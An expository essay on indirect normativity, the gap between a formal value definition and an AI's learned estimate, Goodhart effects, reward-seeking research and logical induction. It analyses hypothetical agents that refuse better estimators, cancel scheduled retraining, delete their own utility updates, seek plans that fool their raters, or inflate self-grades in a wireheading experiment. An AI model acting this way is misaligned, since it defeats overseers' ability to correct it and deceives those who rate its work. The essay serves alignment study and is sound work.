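# The gap between a formal definition of values and an AI's learned estimate of it

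## A written definition of values, and an AI's estimate of it

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an approach to giving an AI a goal without first working out what the goal should contain. The designer describes a process that would find what people value, such as long and careful reflection by a particular person, and sets the AI to pursue whatever that process would conclude. The description can be as exact as any mathematical function, but no machine can carry out the process. The AI therefore has to estimate how the process would rate each plan, using what it has learned from limited data. Some of these estimates will be too high, and an AI that searches many plans for the one with the highest estimate may well choose a plan it has overrated.

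People define values indirectly because specifying them directly looks hopeless. *Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on the approach, allows that a utility function (a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is) could probably describe a person's preferences. But the function is unlikely to have a simple specification, and even if it has one, the person doesn't know it. The person can instead write a short, indirect definition: the utility of a world is how good I would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. Someone who expects powerful AI soon, and doesn't expect to settle moral philosophy first, can then leave the philosophy to the hypothetical reflection.

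A goal of this kind can guide behaviour before anyone has evaluated it. *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the AI to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs, and who acts on their best guesses while trying to learn more about her. Similarly, the AI doesn't need to run the process that defines its goal. It only needs beliefs about the result, and some of those could be firm early on, such as the belief that the result would count against torturing people.

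### Three ways to write the definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built his definition around one human brain and an imaginary computer. The definition begins with high-resolution data about a real person. Many mathematical models would reproduce those data, and the definition picks the simplest, as *Superintelligence 21* recounts. It then connects the modeled person to a computer with no limit on speed or memory. A mathematical definition can assume such a computer because a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has unlimited memory and nobody has to wait for it to finish. The modeled person can use the computer to make comfortable surroundings, create copies of himself or other colleagues, and think for as long as they all need. The process ends by outputting a single number, and the AI's goal is for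 that number to be as high as possible.

A sealed-off computation can output a number that depends on what an AI does in the real world, because the people inside the computation have an unlimited computer. They can use it to simulate entire universes, find the one that contains the AI, watch what it does there and set the number accordingly. An AI that understands this has reason to act in ways they would approve of, even though no signal ever passes between it and them.

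To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that the consequences would not obviously be terrible if an AI pursued it without caveats or restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, published MetaEthical.AI in 2019. It derives values from the workings of the brain, whereas Christiano's definition relies on a modeled person's verdict. Her introduction to the project, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. Given those, the code looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. A candidate algorithm has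 to match the brain's causal structure, compress its behaviour well, and represent the person as reasonably coherent and rational, which philosophers call charity.

The algorithm covers people's standards for deciding what to value and how to decide, as well as their choices among actions. Ku's code simulates many ways the brain might develop and pools the resulting values. It gives most weight to the developments that best satisfy the person's own standards without changing their values for unrelated reasons, such as noise or bias. The program is written in setlX, a language based on set theory. Ku reported automated tests for around 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, and noted that the code is hard to test on current machines because it is written for an infinitely powerful computer.

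Her design commits to much more philosophy than Christiano's. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's in this respect because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is the most recent of the three proposals. Leake and Persson wrote out its mathematics at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a large file of random data, the "question". The user opens it, spends a fixed interval (say a day) thinking, and saves a file of the same size in reply. What the user actually writes hardly matters. The random file is so long that it should occur nowhere else by chance, so a formula can use it to pick out this moment in this world from among all the universes a computer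 could simulate. The AI's goal depends on what the reply would have contained if the question file had held other text, such as a request to return a good scoring of actions.

The hypothetical user replies in a formal mathematical language, and the formula evaluates the reply to get a function that scores each available action from 0 to 1. A day is a short time to work out what people value, but the reply may contain another QACI query with the day's notes as its question, so a chain of hypothetical days can continue for as long as the user likes. The formula also has to account for uncertainty about the laws of physics and where in the world the files are. Its simplest version averages the scores over all hypotheses about these, giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

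Leake and Persson describe the AI as a program that makes guesses about this score and returns an action based on them. They assume such a program and do not construct one. Orthogonal treats building it as a separate task. Half of the organisation's plan is to find a formal goal that would lead to good worlds, and the other half is to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. The quality of the guesses depends entirely on the AI's design, and a perfect formula for the goal would not by itself improve them.

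### Uncomputable and intractable

Two different obstacles stand between an AI and the exact value of these definitions.

A quantity is intractable if a computer could work it out in principle, but only with more time or memory than any real machine has. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of Christiano's proposal, likens his goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This number takes one line to define, and a program that counts the primes is easy to write and would eventually stop. But the bound alone has more than 10^30 binary digits, so no physical computer will ever get far. An intractable quantity can still be easy to estimate. By the prime number theorem, the count is close to the bound divided by its natural logarithm, and for a bound of this size the formula is off by only about one part in 10^30. We can trust that estimate because mathematicians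 have proved how small its error is, but nobody has a comparable theorem about the conclusions of a simulated philosopher.

A quantity is uncomputable if no program, however long it runs, returns the right answer for every input. The term applies to rules that cover many inputs, since some program can simply print any single number. The relevant example here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

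No program can compute this length for every string. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, use the first program to measure each one, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The two programs together might take up ten thousand bits. A program of ten thousand bits would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

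All three proposals rely on some measure of simplicity, for much the same reason. Infinitely many models, some of them absurd, fit any finite set of data about a brain or a world, so a definition needs a rule for choosing among them. Christiano's proposal uses the simplest system that matches the brain data, and Ku's uses the algorithm that best compresses the brain's behaviour.

In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, a reader expected to find functions in the code that nobody knows how to compute. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part she knew of was the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity, which some finite approximation could replace. The rest should be computable, she wrote, but the amount of computation may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". This is partly because her code examines how a brain responds to all possible inputs. A system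 with only 300 on-off inputs has 2^300 combinations of them, or about 10^90, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Leake and Persson suggest a simplicity weight for QACI in which every program that has the object in question on its tape after n steps contributes 1/(2^L × (n + 1))², where L is the program's length in bits. Long programs and long running times both shrink the contribution, so a finite sum can get arbitrarily close to the full total. This stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity is therefore computable in principle, though hopelessly slow. Other parts of QACI are uncomputable. The formula ranges over programs that halt on every input, and no procedure can identify all of those. The user's reply can also be any expression in the formal language, including one that nobody could evaluate.

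For an AI that has to act this week, the two obstacles come to much the same thing, because it needs an estimate either way. The difference shows up when someone wants to check the estimate. With an intractable definition, researchers can run a scaled-down version, such as a shorter reflection, and compare the result with the AI's guess. With an uncomputable one, even modest cases can stay open: a person who has found a short program for some data generally cannot be sure that no shorter one exists. (How close an approximation can come is a separate matter.)

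### Values, definition and estimate

Write V for human values, meaning what people actually care about; D for the definition, the exact written specification of how good an option is; and D̂ for the estimate, the number that the AI's learned estimator returns for that option. It is convenient to treat all three as numbers on one scale, although human values may not really come in that form. The total error on an option then splits into two parts:

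D̂ − V = (D̂ − D) + (D − V)

The term D̂ − D is the estimation gap. It is positive when the AI overrates the option by its own definition. The term D − V measures how far the definition misses what people care about, and it would remain even if the AI knew D perfectly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a definition of values that refers to human brains in a way that makes giving everyone heroin the best outcome. An AI with complete knowledge of that definition would have no estimation gap, and it would still give everyone heroin. Better brain scans and faster computers can shrink the estimation gap, but they can't fix a mistake in the definition.

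Notation varies by author. Yudkowsky also uses V for human values, but he uses T for the formal definition and U for the AI's current estimate of it. Christiano uses U for the definition. So an AI that "maximizes U" is pursuing the estimate in Yudkowsky's work and the definition in Christiano's.

In a simplified case, each option is a written plan, and D gives it the score from 0 to 1 that one particular simulated person would give it after a million years of thought. Once the designers have fixed the model of the person and the rules of the simulation, D is computable, because a simulation of fixed length eventually ends. But D is also intractable, because a computer that ran the simulation a thousand times faster than real time would still need a thousand years to score each plan.

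D̂ comes from a neural network. The designers ran much shorter deliberations, some lasting an hour and others a few months, on a large collection of plans. They then trained the network to predict the verdict from the text of the plan. The AI uses that prediction as its guess at the million-year verdict. The network produces a prediction in a fraction of a second, but its training data contain no million-year verdicts.

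Suppose the network rates a plan for reorganizing a country's hospitals at 0.9. The simulated person also likes the plan after a month, but notices a flaw after some forty thousand years, and the verdict eventually settles at 0.3. The estimation gap for this plan is +0.6. For another plan, the network might return 0.2 where the settled verdict would be 0.7, a gap of −0.5. An AI that picks plans by their estimates may carry out the overrated plan, and it will pass over the underrated one and lose whatever good that plan would have done. Whether anyone should trust a person who has been thinking for a million years is a question about the distance between D and V.

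Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for purposes of control. Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, counted in one particular way. Before the rule, that ratio was evidence of how sound a bank was. Afterwards, accountants arrange the balance sheet to reach 3%, and the ratio is much weaker evidence. The law can apply to both of the gaps above, since D stands in for V and D̂ stands in for D. It can apply even when nobody is gaming the measure, because selecting the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select an overestimate, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. So the network in the million-year case might follow D closely across thousands of ordinary plans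 and still be badly wrong about the plan that the AI chooses, because the AI chose it for its high estimate.

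## Pursuing the definition and pursuing the estimate

An AI that carries out the overrated hospital plan makes an error by the standard of D, but we can't tell from the action alone what the AI was aiming at. Drift here means that designers give an AI the goal D, but its behaviour follows D̂ where the two differ. This can happen in three ways, some much harder to correct than others.

The AI may aim at D and be mistaken. In that case, it treats the network's 0.9 as evidence about the million-year verdict, the way a doctor treats a test result, and drops the plan if it learns of the flaw in time.

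The AI may instead contain a planning program that sends each candidate plan to the network and carries out the one with the highest number. Nothing in this program refers to D. The designers trained the network with D in mind, but the planner would run the same way if they had trained the network on film reviews. If they retrain the network, the planner chooses plans by the new numbers.

The worst case is an AI that writes D̂ into itself or a successor as the goal. An AI that builds a faster version of itself has to give the new version some goal. The trained network is compact and ready to run, while D describes a million years of thought, so copying the network is the convenient choice. The successor's only goal is then to get a high number from that network. Evidence that the simulated person would reject the hospital plan has no bearing on that goal, and retraining the network would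 interfere with it.

An agent that aims at D and an agent that aims at the estimate of D differ in how they respond when somebody offers to change the estimator. They may well make the same choice in any single case, because nobody can compute D, so the agent that aims at D also has to pick the plan with the best estimate.

### Would the agent accept a better estimator?

Suppose the AI has two plans. The network rates the hospital plan at 0.9 and a more modest plan to open some new clinics at 0.6. The AI is confident in the clinic rating but less confident in the hospital rating, because the deliberations in the network's training data lasted a few months at most. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the verdict on the hospital plan is 0.9 and a 40% chance that a hidden flaw brings it down to 0.3. An engineer offers to replace the network with one that reliably detects such flaws.

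An AI that aims at D expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 from the hospital plan. That is more than it expects from the clinics, so without the new network it would reorganize the hospitals. With the new network, it would reorganize the hospitals if the plan is sound and open the clinics if it isn't, for an expected 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The new network is therefore worth 0.12 to this AI. Even a mediocre one, which catches the flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm, would be worth 0.06.

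An AI whose goal is the present network's number can have exactly the same beliefs about the flaw, but the flaw doesn't matter to it. If it keeps the network, it reorganizes the hospitals and scores 0.9. If it accepts the replacement, there is a 40% chance that it will open clinics instead, which the present network rates at 0.6, so it expects only 0.78. It has a reason to refuse the upgrade, because accepting would lower its expected score by 0.12.

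The gain for the AI that aims at D is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sketches the proof and traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson, around 1930. An agent must choose among acts, and u_ij is the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible outcomes E_1, E_2 and so on. Good's inequality is

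Σ_k max_j Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij ≥ max_j Σ_k Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij

The left side is the expected utility of observing before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing straight away. The left side can't be smaller, because observing first lets the agent pick a different act for each outcome instead of one act for all of them. The two sides are equal only if the same act would be best whatever the agent observed. For example, if the clinics were worth 0.2, even a flawed hospital plan would beat them, and the new network would be worth nothing.

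The proof assumes that making the observation has no downside in itself and doesn't alter what the acts would achieve, and that the agent revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. It assumes nothing about what the agent wants, so it also applies to an agent that wants a high D̂. Such an agent loses nothing by reading the new network's output, since it can ignore it, but it does lose when the new network takes over its later choices. An agent with either goal could accept a second opinion, so the test has to offer a replacement that will steer the AI from then on.

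An estimator has to meet a higher standard to make someone's decisions than to supply them with evidence. *Deference Done Better*, by the philosophers Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), proves that someone prefers to make every decision with an expert's opinions instead of their own exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate on every reasonable measure of accuracy. In one example, there are two possibilities, and the "expert" always gives 80% to the false one. Someone who knows this and starts at 50–50 should never let the expert place their bets, but they could learn the truth from the expert's opinion and bet the other way.

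A better estimator in this sense can still have faults. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she reports 75% confidence. It would still be better to let her decide, whatever the stakes of the bet. Trust can also be limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who deserves deference about tomorrow's rain but not about your old bananas. An AI that aims at D might likewise accept a new network for hospital plans but reject it for constitutional reform.

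For a clearer test, suppose the engineer's second offer is a network that returns 1 for every plan, so the AI would in effect choose between the hospitals and the clinics at random. The expected scores are as follows.

| What the AI wants | Keep the network | Network that detects flaws | Network that always returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high value of D | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| A high number from the present network | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
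| A high number from whichever network is installed | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Only the AI that aims at D accepts the better network, and only the AI that seeks a high number from any source accepts the useless one. Observation-utility agents, which score future outcomes with their current utility function, belong in the middle row. The simple planner has no row because it has no fixed response to replacing its network. If the replacement appears among its candidate plans, whether the planner chooses it depends on how the current network rates the text of that plan.

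A single decision to accept or refuse a new estimator is weak evidence of whether an AI aims at D or D̂. An AI that aims at D may refuse a good estimator because it distrusts the engineer or because installing it would take too long, and one that aims at D̂ may accept it because it expects worse treatment if it refuses. A consistent pattern would be stronger evidence, such as an AI accepting upgrades even when they are sure to lower the ratings of its favourite plans.

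### The definition as a pointer

People who work on definitions like QACI often expect a capable AI to close the estimation gap by itself. In response to the objection that nobody can compute QACI, *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that any sufficiently advanced AI will come to understand human values very well, whether or not it is aligned with them, because people are part of the world it has to model. On this view, the designers don't have to supply that knowledge, only a utility function that points to the right thing within it.

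The process in the definition can therefore be as impractical as the designers like. If it would eventually arrive at people's coherent extrapolated volition (what they would want if they knew more and had thought further), the AI will work that out and can then investigate their volition directly by much more practical means. If the definition leads somewhere else, the AI will work that out too and pursue the other thing. On this view, almost all the risk lies in D − V, and the AI will close the gap D̂ − D on its own.

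A commenter on the essay uses an example from the philosophy of language to defend the idea of pointing. A person can refer to "the contents of the box I see in front of me" without knowing what is in it. The description determines what they are referring to, and they can find out what the contents are later.

Ku takes a related but more guarded view of her own proposal. She expects that a scaled-down version would have to use heuristics and approximations, with ordinary data about people in place of complete brain models. But she still thinks it important for the AI to have an accurate concept of what it is approximating. Without that concept, the AI would have no standard beyond the heuristic itself, and so no reason to throw out a heuristic that turns out to be misleading.

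Both views fit the mathematics above, provided that the AI aims at D. Such an AI gains from every improvement in its estimator, so it will look for improvements and make them. The pointer argument assumes that an AI already has the formal goal, and concerns what that AI would do.

Timing is a further difficulty. One reader asks how to prevent a catastrophic mistake while the AI is too limited to understand the goal fully but confident enough to do useful work. The essay's author replies that QACI may need something like a "Hippocratic principle", and is about 60% confident that AI will be less prone to overconfidence than people are. That hope is reasonable, but the author in effect concedes that an AI that will eventually estimate D very well can do irreversible damage first.

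### An approximate goal that resists correction

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2014 paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* had already described what might go wrong. His agents learn a model of their environment, and a fixed procedure derives a utility function from it. The model is only approximate because the agents learn it from a limited history with limited computation. Hibbard concluded that the utility function also only approximates an ideal one that would express the designers' intentions, and that the difference between the two could cause behaviour that violates those intentions.

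The natural remedy is to keep updating the utility function as the model improves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains why an agent might delete these updates. They are part of the agent's program, but the agent chooses its actions to maximize its current utility function. It may calculate that deleting the updates would increase future utility as measured by that function. If it deletes them, the approximation stops improving. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, where "definition" means the agent's program, not D. The same inconsistency arises for any agent that maximizes something under a constraint, since removing the constraint would let it score higher.

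In the hospital example, the update might be a retraining run planned for next year, using deliberations long enough to reveal the flaw. An agent that uses its current network to judge this run compares 0.9 with 0.78 and cancels the run. The designers meant the AI to pursue D and scheduled updates to bring its estimate closer to D, but the agent treats that schedule as an obstacle.

Hibbard's solution, in the book's eighth chapter, is an agent that models its own valuations. For each past action, the agent scores the history that followed, using the utility function its procedure would have produced just before that action. It then learns to predict these scores from its actions and chooses the next action with the highest predicted score. Because the utility function changes from one step to the next, the agent has to learn how the procedure changes it. The agent's predictions of value then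 include these updates, so it no longer has the same motive to delete them.

The repair creates a new problem. If the agent learns that the scores follow people's changing values, it can raise the scores by making people easier to please. Hibbard considered evaluating everything by people's values at one date and having the program move the date forward from time to time, but this brings the inconsistency back, because the agent would choose its actions as if the date were fixed. He settled on a filter that scores the same events with people's values from before and after an action, and gives the action a value of zero if the change in values raised the score.

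Hibbard claimed only that the self-modeling design makes self-sabotage less likely. He did not prove that such an agent would keep to its design, and proposed estimating the probability of failure instead. An earlier theorem in the book covers agents that maximize expected utility exactly and interact with the world only through their observations and actions, but the self-modeling agent meets neither condition. The agent also learns from past updates how its utility function changes. If those updates were small corrections, it may poorly predict the results of a large one.

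### Agents that pursue evaluations

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to making an AI care about ratings at all. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he imagines a mother who can choose what her child will care about. She could make the child care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the second case, the child has a reason to deceive her, which gets stronger as he gets cleverer. Similarly, an AI that seeks high ratings for its plans will search for plans that fool whatever does the rating.

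The better-estimator test also distinguishes the two children. Suppose the school might start sending the mother accurate weekly reports. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to mind and may find the reports useful, but the child who cares about his mother's evaluation will want to stop them if he has been coasting.

Turner's argument applies even if the rater is a mathematical function, with no physical device for the AI to tamper with. The function could return, for example, the number of diamonds that a group of enhanced humans would expect from a plan after thinking about it for 5,000 years. He points out that the enormous space of possible plans will include a sequence of commands that impairs the people who read it and makes them return a huge number. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a rater that can withstand an AI of comparable intelligence.

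He also applies this to versions of indirect normativity that make an AI optimize an idealized judge's verdicts. If a plan would corrupt the simulated person and earn a verdict of 1, then D is 1 for that plan, and the fault lies in D − V. If the simulated person would see through the plan but the network would still predict a high verdict, the fault lies in the estimation gap. An AI that aims at D̂ searches for plans of the second kind, while an AI that aims at D has no motive to, because fooling its own network does nothing to increase D.

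Several commenters think Turner gives up too much. One would spend the first 4,999 years on careful self-improvement before looking at the plan, and would return an error code if it still seemed unsafe to evaluate. Turner replies that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure will fail against a strong enough search. Another commenter objects that planning is useful, so somebody will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and researchers should learn to make them safe. Turner agrees that planning is unavoidable, but he objects to searching over every possible plan. He estimates that he usually considers three at most.

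The hardest objection for Turner is that humans fairly often arrive at cults or destructive ideologies when they search through ideas, even though they aren't trying to fool their own judgment. An AI as capable as a whole society would have to search at least as much, and might do worse. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that an agent that tries to avoid them is far better off than one that tries to find them.

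One reader notes that a sensible agent would consider the consequences of its method for choosing plans, as well as the consequences of each plan. If the method is to search every plan and take the one rated highest, the agent can foresee that it will probably choose a plan its rater has misjudged. An AI that aims at the definition, D, can use this prediction to choose a better method, whereas an AI that aims at the learned estimate, D̂, would welcome the misjudged plan because of its high rating.

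### What a trained network would aim at

Programmers can build the distinction into a conventional program by having it keep a probability distribution over D for each plan and treat the network's output as one measurement among others. But nobody writes down the goal of a network that learns to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No training run contains a million-year verdict, so the scores come from D̂ or something like it.

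As long as the plan that is best by D is also best by D̂, a network that aims at either one earns the same reward, and training can produce an aim that nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level and learned only to run right. Apollo Research reports that the paper's own experiments indicate that reinforcement learning can make models seek reward more as training goes on.

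Where D and D̂ disagree, the pressure goes one way. Suppose a network sometimes reasons about what D would favour and sometimes about what the estimator will reward, and that the two lines of thought lead to the same plan in 95 cases out of 100. In the other five, reasoning about D leads to the clinics, for a reward of 0.6, and reasoning about the estimator leads to the hospitals, for 0.9. The average advantage is only 0.015 per case, but if the network predicts the estimator well, no case pushes in the opposite direction. (Early in training it may predict the estimator poorly, and thinking about D may then be the best way to earn reward.)

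Recent experiments support the general mechanism. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate how a trait spreads to its covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, the reward depended only on the quality of the actions, not on a separate trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared in the policy's behaviour could not spread. Something like an aim could spread through such a correlation without anyone rewarding it directly.

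The variety of training may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. But "aim at D" would also work in many environments, and neither result shows that it would lose to reward-seeking when D and D̂ rarely disagree.

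*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a more direct demonstration. A small language model (Llama-3.1-8B) wrote summaries and graded its own work. When its grades determined its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an external evaluation set the reward, both were about 0.20. In a third condition, the model still graded itself, but the grades didn't affect the reward. It was somewhat overconfident, but training did not inflate its grades further. So training improved whichever number determined the reward. This doesn't establish that the model wanted high grades, since a habit of writing them would produce the same figures.

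The network's state before reinforcement learning begins might favour D. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine which solution it ends up with. A network that already understood D, and usually reasoned about it, might keep doing so if pursuing D̂ seldom led to more reward. Ku's accurate concept could help here, though a network can understand D perfectly and still aim at something else.

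Explaining the purpose of the training to the network may also help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Anthropic's models directly on cases like those in a test of ethical dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents that explained how the models should act, and why, had benefits that carried over to some very different situations. Designers might similarly train a network on an account of D and of the ways D̂ falls short of it, as well as on the ratings. Nobody has shown that this works for a definition as remote from ordinary behaviour as a million-year verdict.

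Another idea is to score the AI's choices with a better estimator than the one it had when it made them. For example, if the network learned to rate plans from month-long deliberations, a panel could deliberate for ten years over the plans it chose. The AI would then be rewarded for accepting upgrades. But the reward would still come from an estimate, and a network could learn to pursue the panel's verdict rather than what the simulated person would think after a million years.

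The result is hard to check for the same reason it is hard to produce. *From personas to intentions* argues that behaviour on ordinary test cases can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, and that researchers also need to examine a model's internals and intervene in ways that make the motives produce different behaviour. One such intervention is to offer the network a better estimator. This test would be most informative on a network that had never met such an offer, because a network rewarded in training for accepting upgrades might accept the next one for the sake of the reward.

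## What an agent can know about a value it cannot compute

The AI in the hospital example gave a 60% chance to a verdict that no computer will ever work out. Probability theory doesn't strictly allow this, because the definition already settles the verdict, just as the definition of π settles each of its digits. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in logic every statement implies a true one. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. So a perfectly consistent reasoner must be certain either that the digit is a 7 or that it isn't, and can't give the claim a probability of 10%.

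People often have such beliefs, though, and some are well founded. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should give each possible digit a 10% probability. Mathematicians can have good evidence for a conjecture, such as the twin prime conjecture, without a proof. This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty, because the person has all the facts that settle the question but hasn't done the computation. Doubt about an unseen coin toss is different, because thinking can't reveal how the coin landed.

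An AI that aims at D is logically uncertain about almost everything that matters to it. Good's theorem on the value of evidence doesn't strictly apply to such an AI, because the theorem assumes beliefs that obey the laws of probability.

### A hash in place of the brain data

People already have some sound beliefs about D, which is the simplest reason to think an AI could have them too. Nobody can compute Christiano's definition, but anyone who understands it expects the modeled person to give a low score to a world full of torture. Christiano argued in his 2012 essay that an AI capable of any reasoning people can do would reach the same conclusion. It would then avoid whatever people suspect would score badly.

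Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, replied by altering the definition. A cryptographic hash function quickly turns a file into a string, called a hash, but there is no practical way to recover the file from the hash. Dai's version of the definition replaces the brain data with a hash of it, long enough to rule out other matches. It starts with a brute-force search for the data that produce this hash and then continues as before. A mathematical definition can include a search of any length, so D has the same value as before for every option, and we still know that torture scores badly. But an AI that has only the text of the definition, and can't break the hash, can't discover this. Dai concluded that we can't safely assume that the AI can carry out all the reasoning that people can.

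The people in Dai's example rely on evidence from outside the text of the definition. They know that the hash came from a scan of somebody's brain, and they know what people are generally like. An AI with access to the same records could use the same evidence, which would give it good reason to believe something about the formula's output that it could never derive from the formula. So the text of D may not be enough, but an AI that also observes the world might still learn what it needs.

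Christiano's essay had a fallback for an AI that can't follow the human reasoning. The AI only has to recognize that people are good at predicting one another, and it can then borrow their models by reasoning about people as people do or by asking them. Dai doubted that either would work. To reason as people do, the AI first needs a usable model of a human. He found it implausible that it could get one from raw brain data with the computing power it was likely to start with, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He also didn't see what the AI would ask people, or how anyone could answer when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

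Dai's doubts about human models look weaker now than they did in 2012. Language models have learned from ordinary text to predict what people say about torture, without emulating a brain or having a formal definition of torture. But an AI still has to connect what it knows about people with the formula it is supposed to maximize, which refers only to Turing machines and scan data. QACI needs a similar step, in which the AI traces a long random file to the day a particular person opened it. Christiano thought the AI would have to understand roughly what was going on in the definition, and he had doubts about this himself, because the AI would be drawing mathematical conclusions from its observations of the world.

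An AI that can't make the connection might try to compute the answer instead. In the same discussion, one reader warned that although an AI doesn't need to run D in principle, it might have to in practice, and might use up the universe doing so. Another reader thought that an AI that could see why taking over the world would be useful could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything, and was more worried that the AI would never do anything at all.

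Beliefs borrowed from people also vary in quality. Almost any plausible account of how the modeled person thinks implies a low score for torture, so the AI can be confident of that score without knowing which account is right. But the verdict on the hospital plan depends on a flaw that appears after forty thousand years of thought, and no living person has a model of that flaw.

### Prices for unproved statements

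Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a general standard for good beliefs about unproved statements. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Every day, a slow prover adds theorems to a list. The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders, and their daily computing time grows at most polynomially with the number of days.

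A trader may hold shares in statements that are not yet settled, so its possible wealth is calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has listed so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover has listed the statement, the trader makes 50 cents a day without risk. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues called such a market a logical inductor and constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion.

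Many other properties follow from this criterion. The price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem is priced at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

The framework also covers quantities such as a verdict between 0 and 1. With precision k, the expected value of a quantity X is

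E_k(X) = (1/k) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)]

In the hospital example, the AI gave a 60% chance to a verdict of 0.9 and a 40% chance to 0.3. With k = 10, the verdict is certain to exceed 0, 0.1 and 0.2, has a 60% chance of exceeding each threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, and can't exceed 0.9. The terms add up to 6.6, and dividing by k gives an expected value of 0.66, as before. A good D̂ would be an expected value of this kind.

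Provability induction is the most useful result for an AI that aims at D. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless list of plans that involve torture, and D scores every one below 0.1. Each statement of the form "D scores plan n below 0.1" is then provable, because a complete record of the simulation would be a proof. The theorem guarantees that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, however long the simulations take. The market prices therefore reflect the pattern well before the prover can check the individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after verifying enough earlier ones.

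The proof uses a hypothetical trader who buys a share in the current statement whenever its price falls below, say, 95 cents. The trader waits for the prover to reach that statement, collects the dollar and starts again. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, the trader would make at least 5 cents over and over from a stake of less than a dollar, which the criterion rules out.

Dai's point about defining torture applies here too, because the theorem requires a program that lists the right plans. A trained classifier could produce the list but would make mistakes. If 2% of the plans on its list are harmless and score well, and no efficient method can pick them out, a separate theorem gives a price of about 98 cents for each statement. Under the same theorem, the market gives a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided such digits really are hard to predict.

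Logical inductors can also learn how statements are related before they learn which ones are true. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the prices in each group eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true. An AI could similarly learn that two plans can't both be the best, long before it knew how good either was.

### What the guarantees leave open

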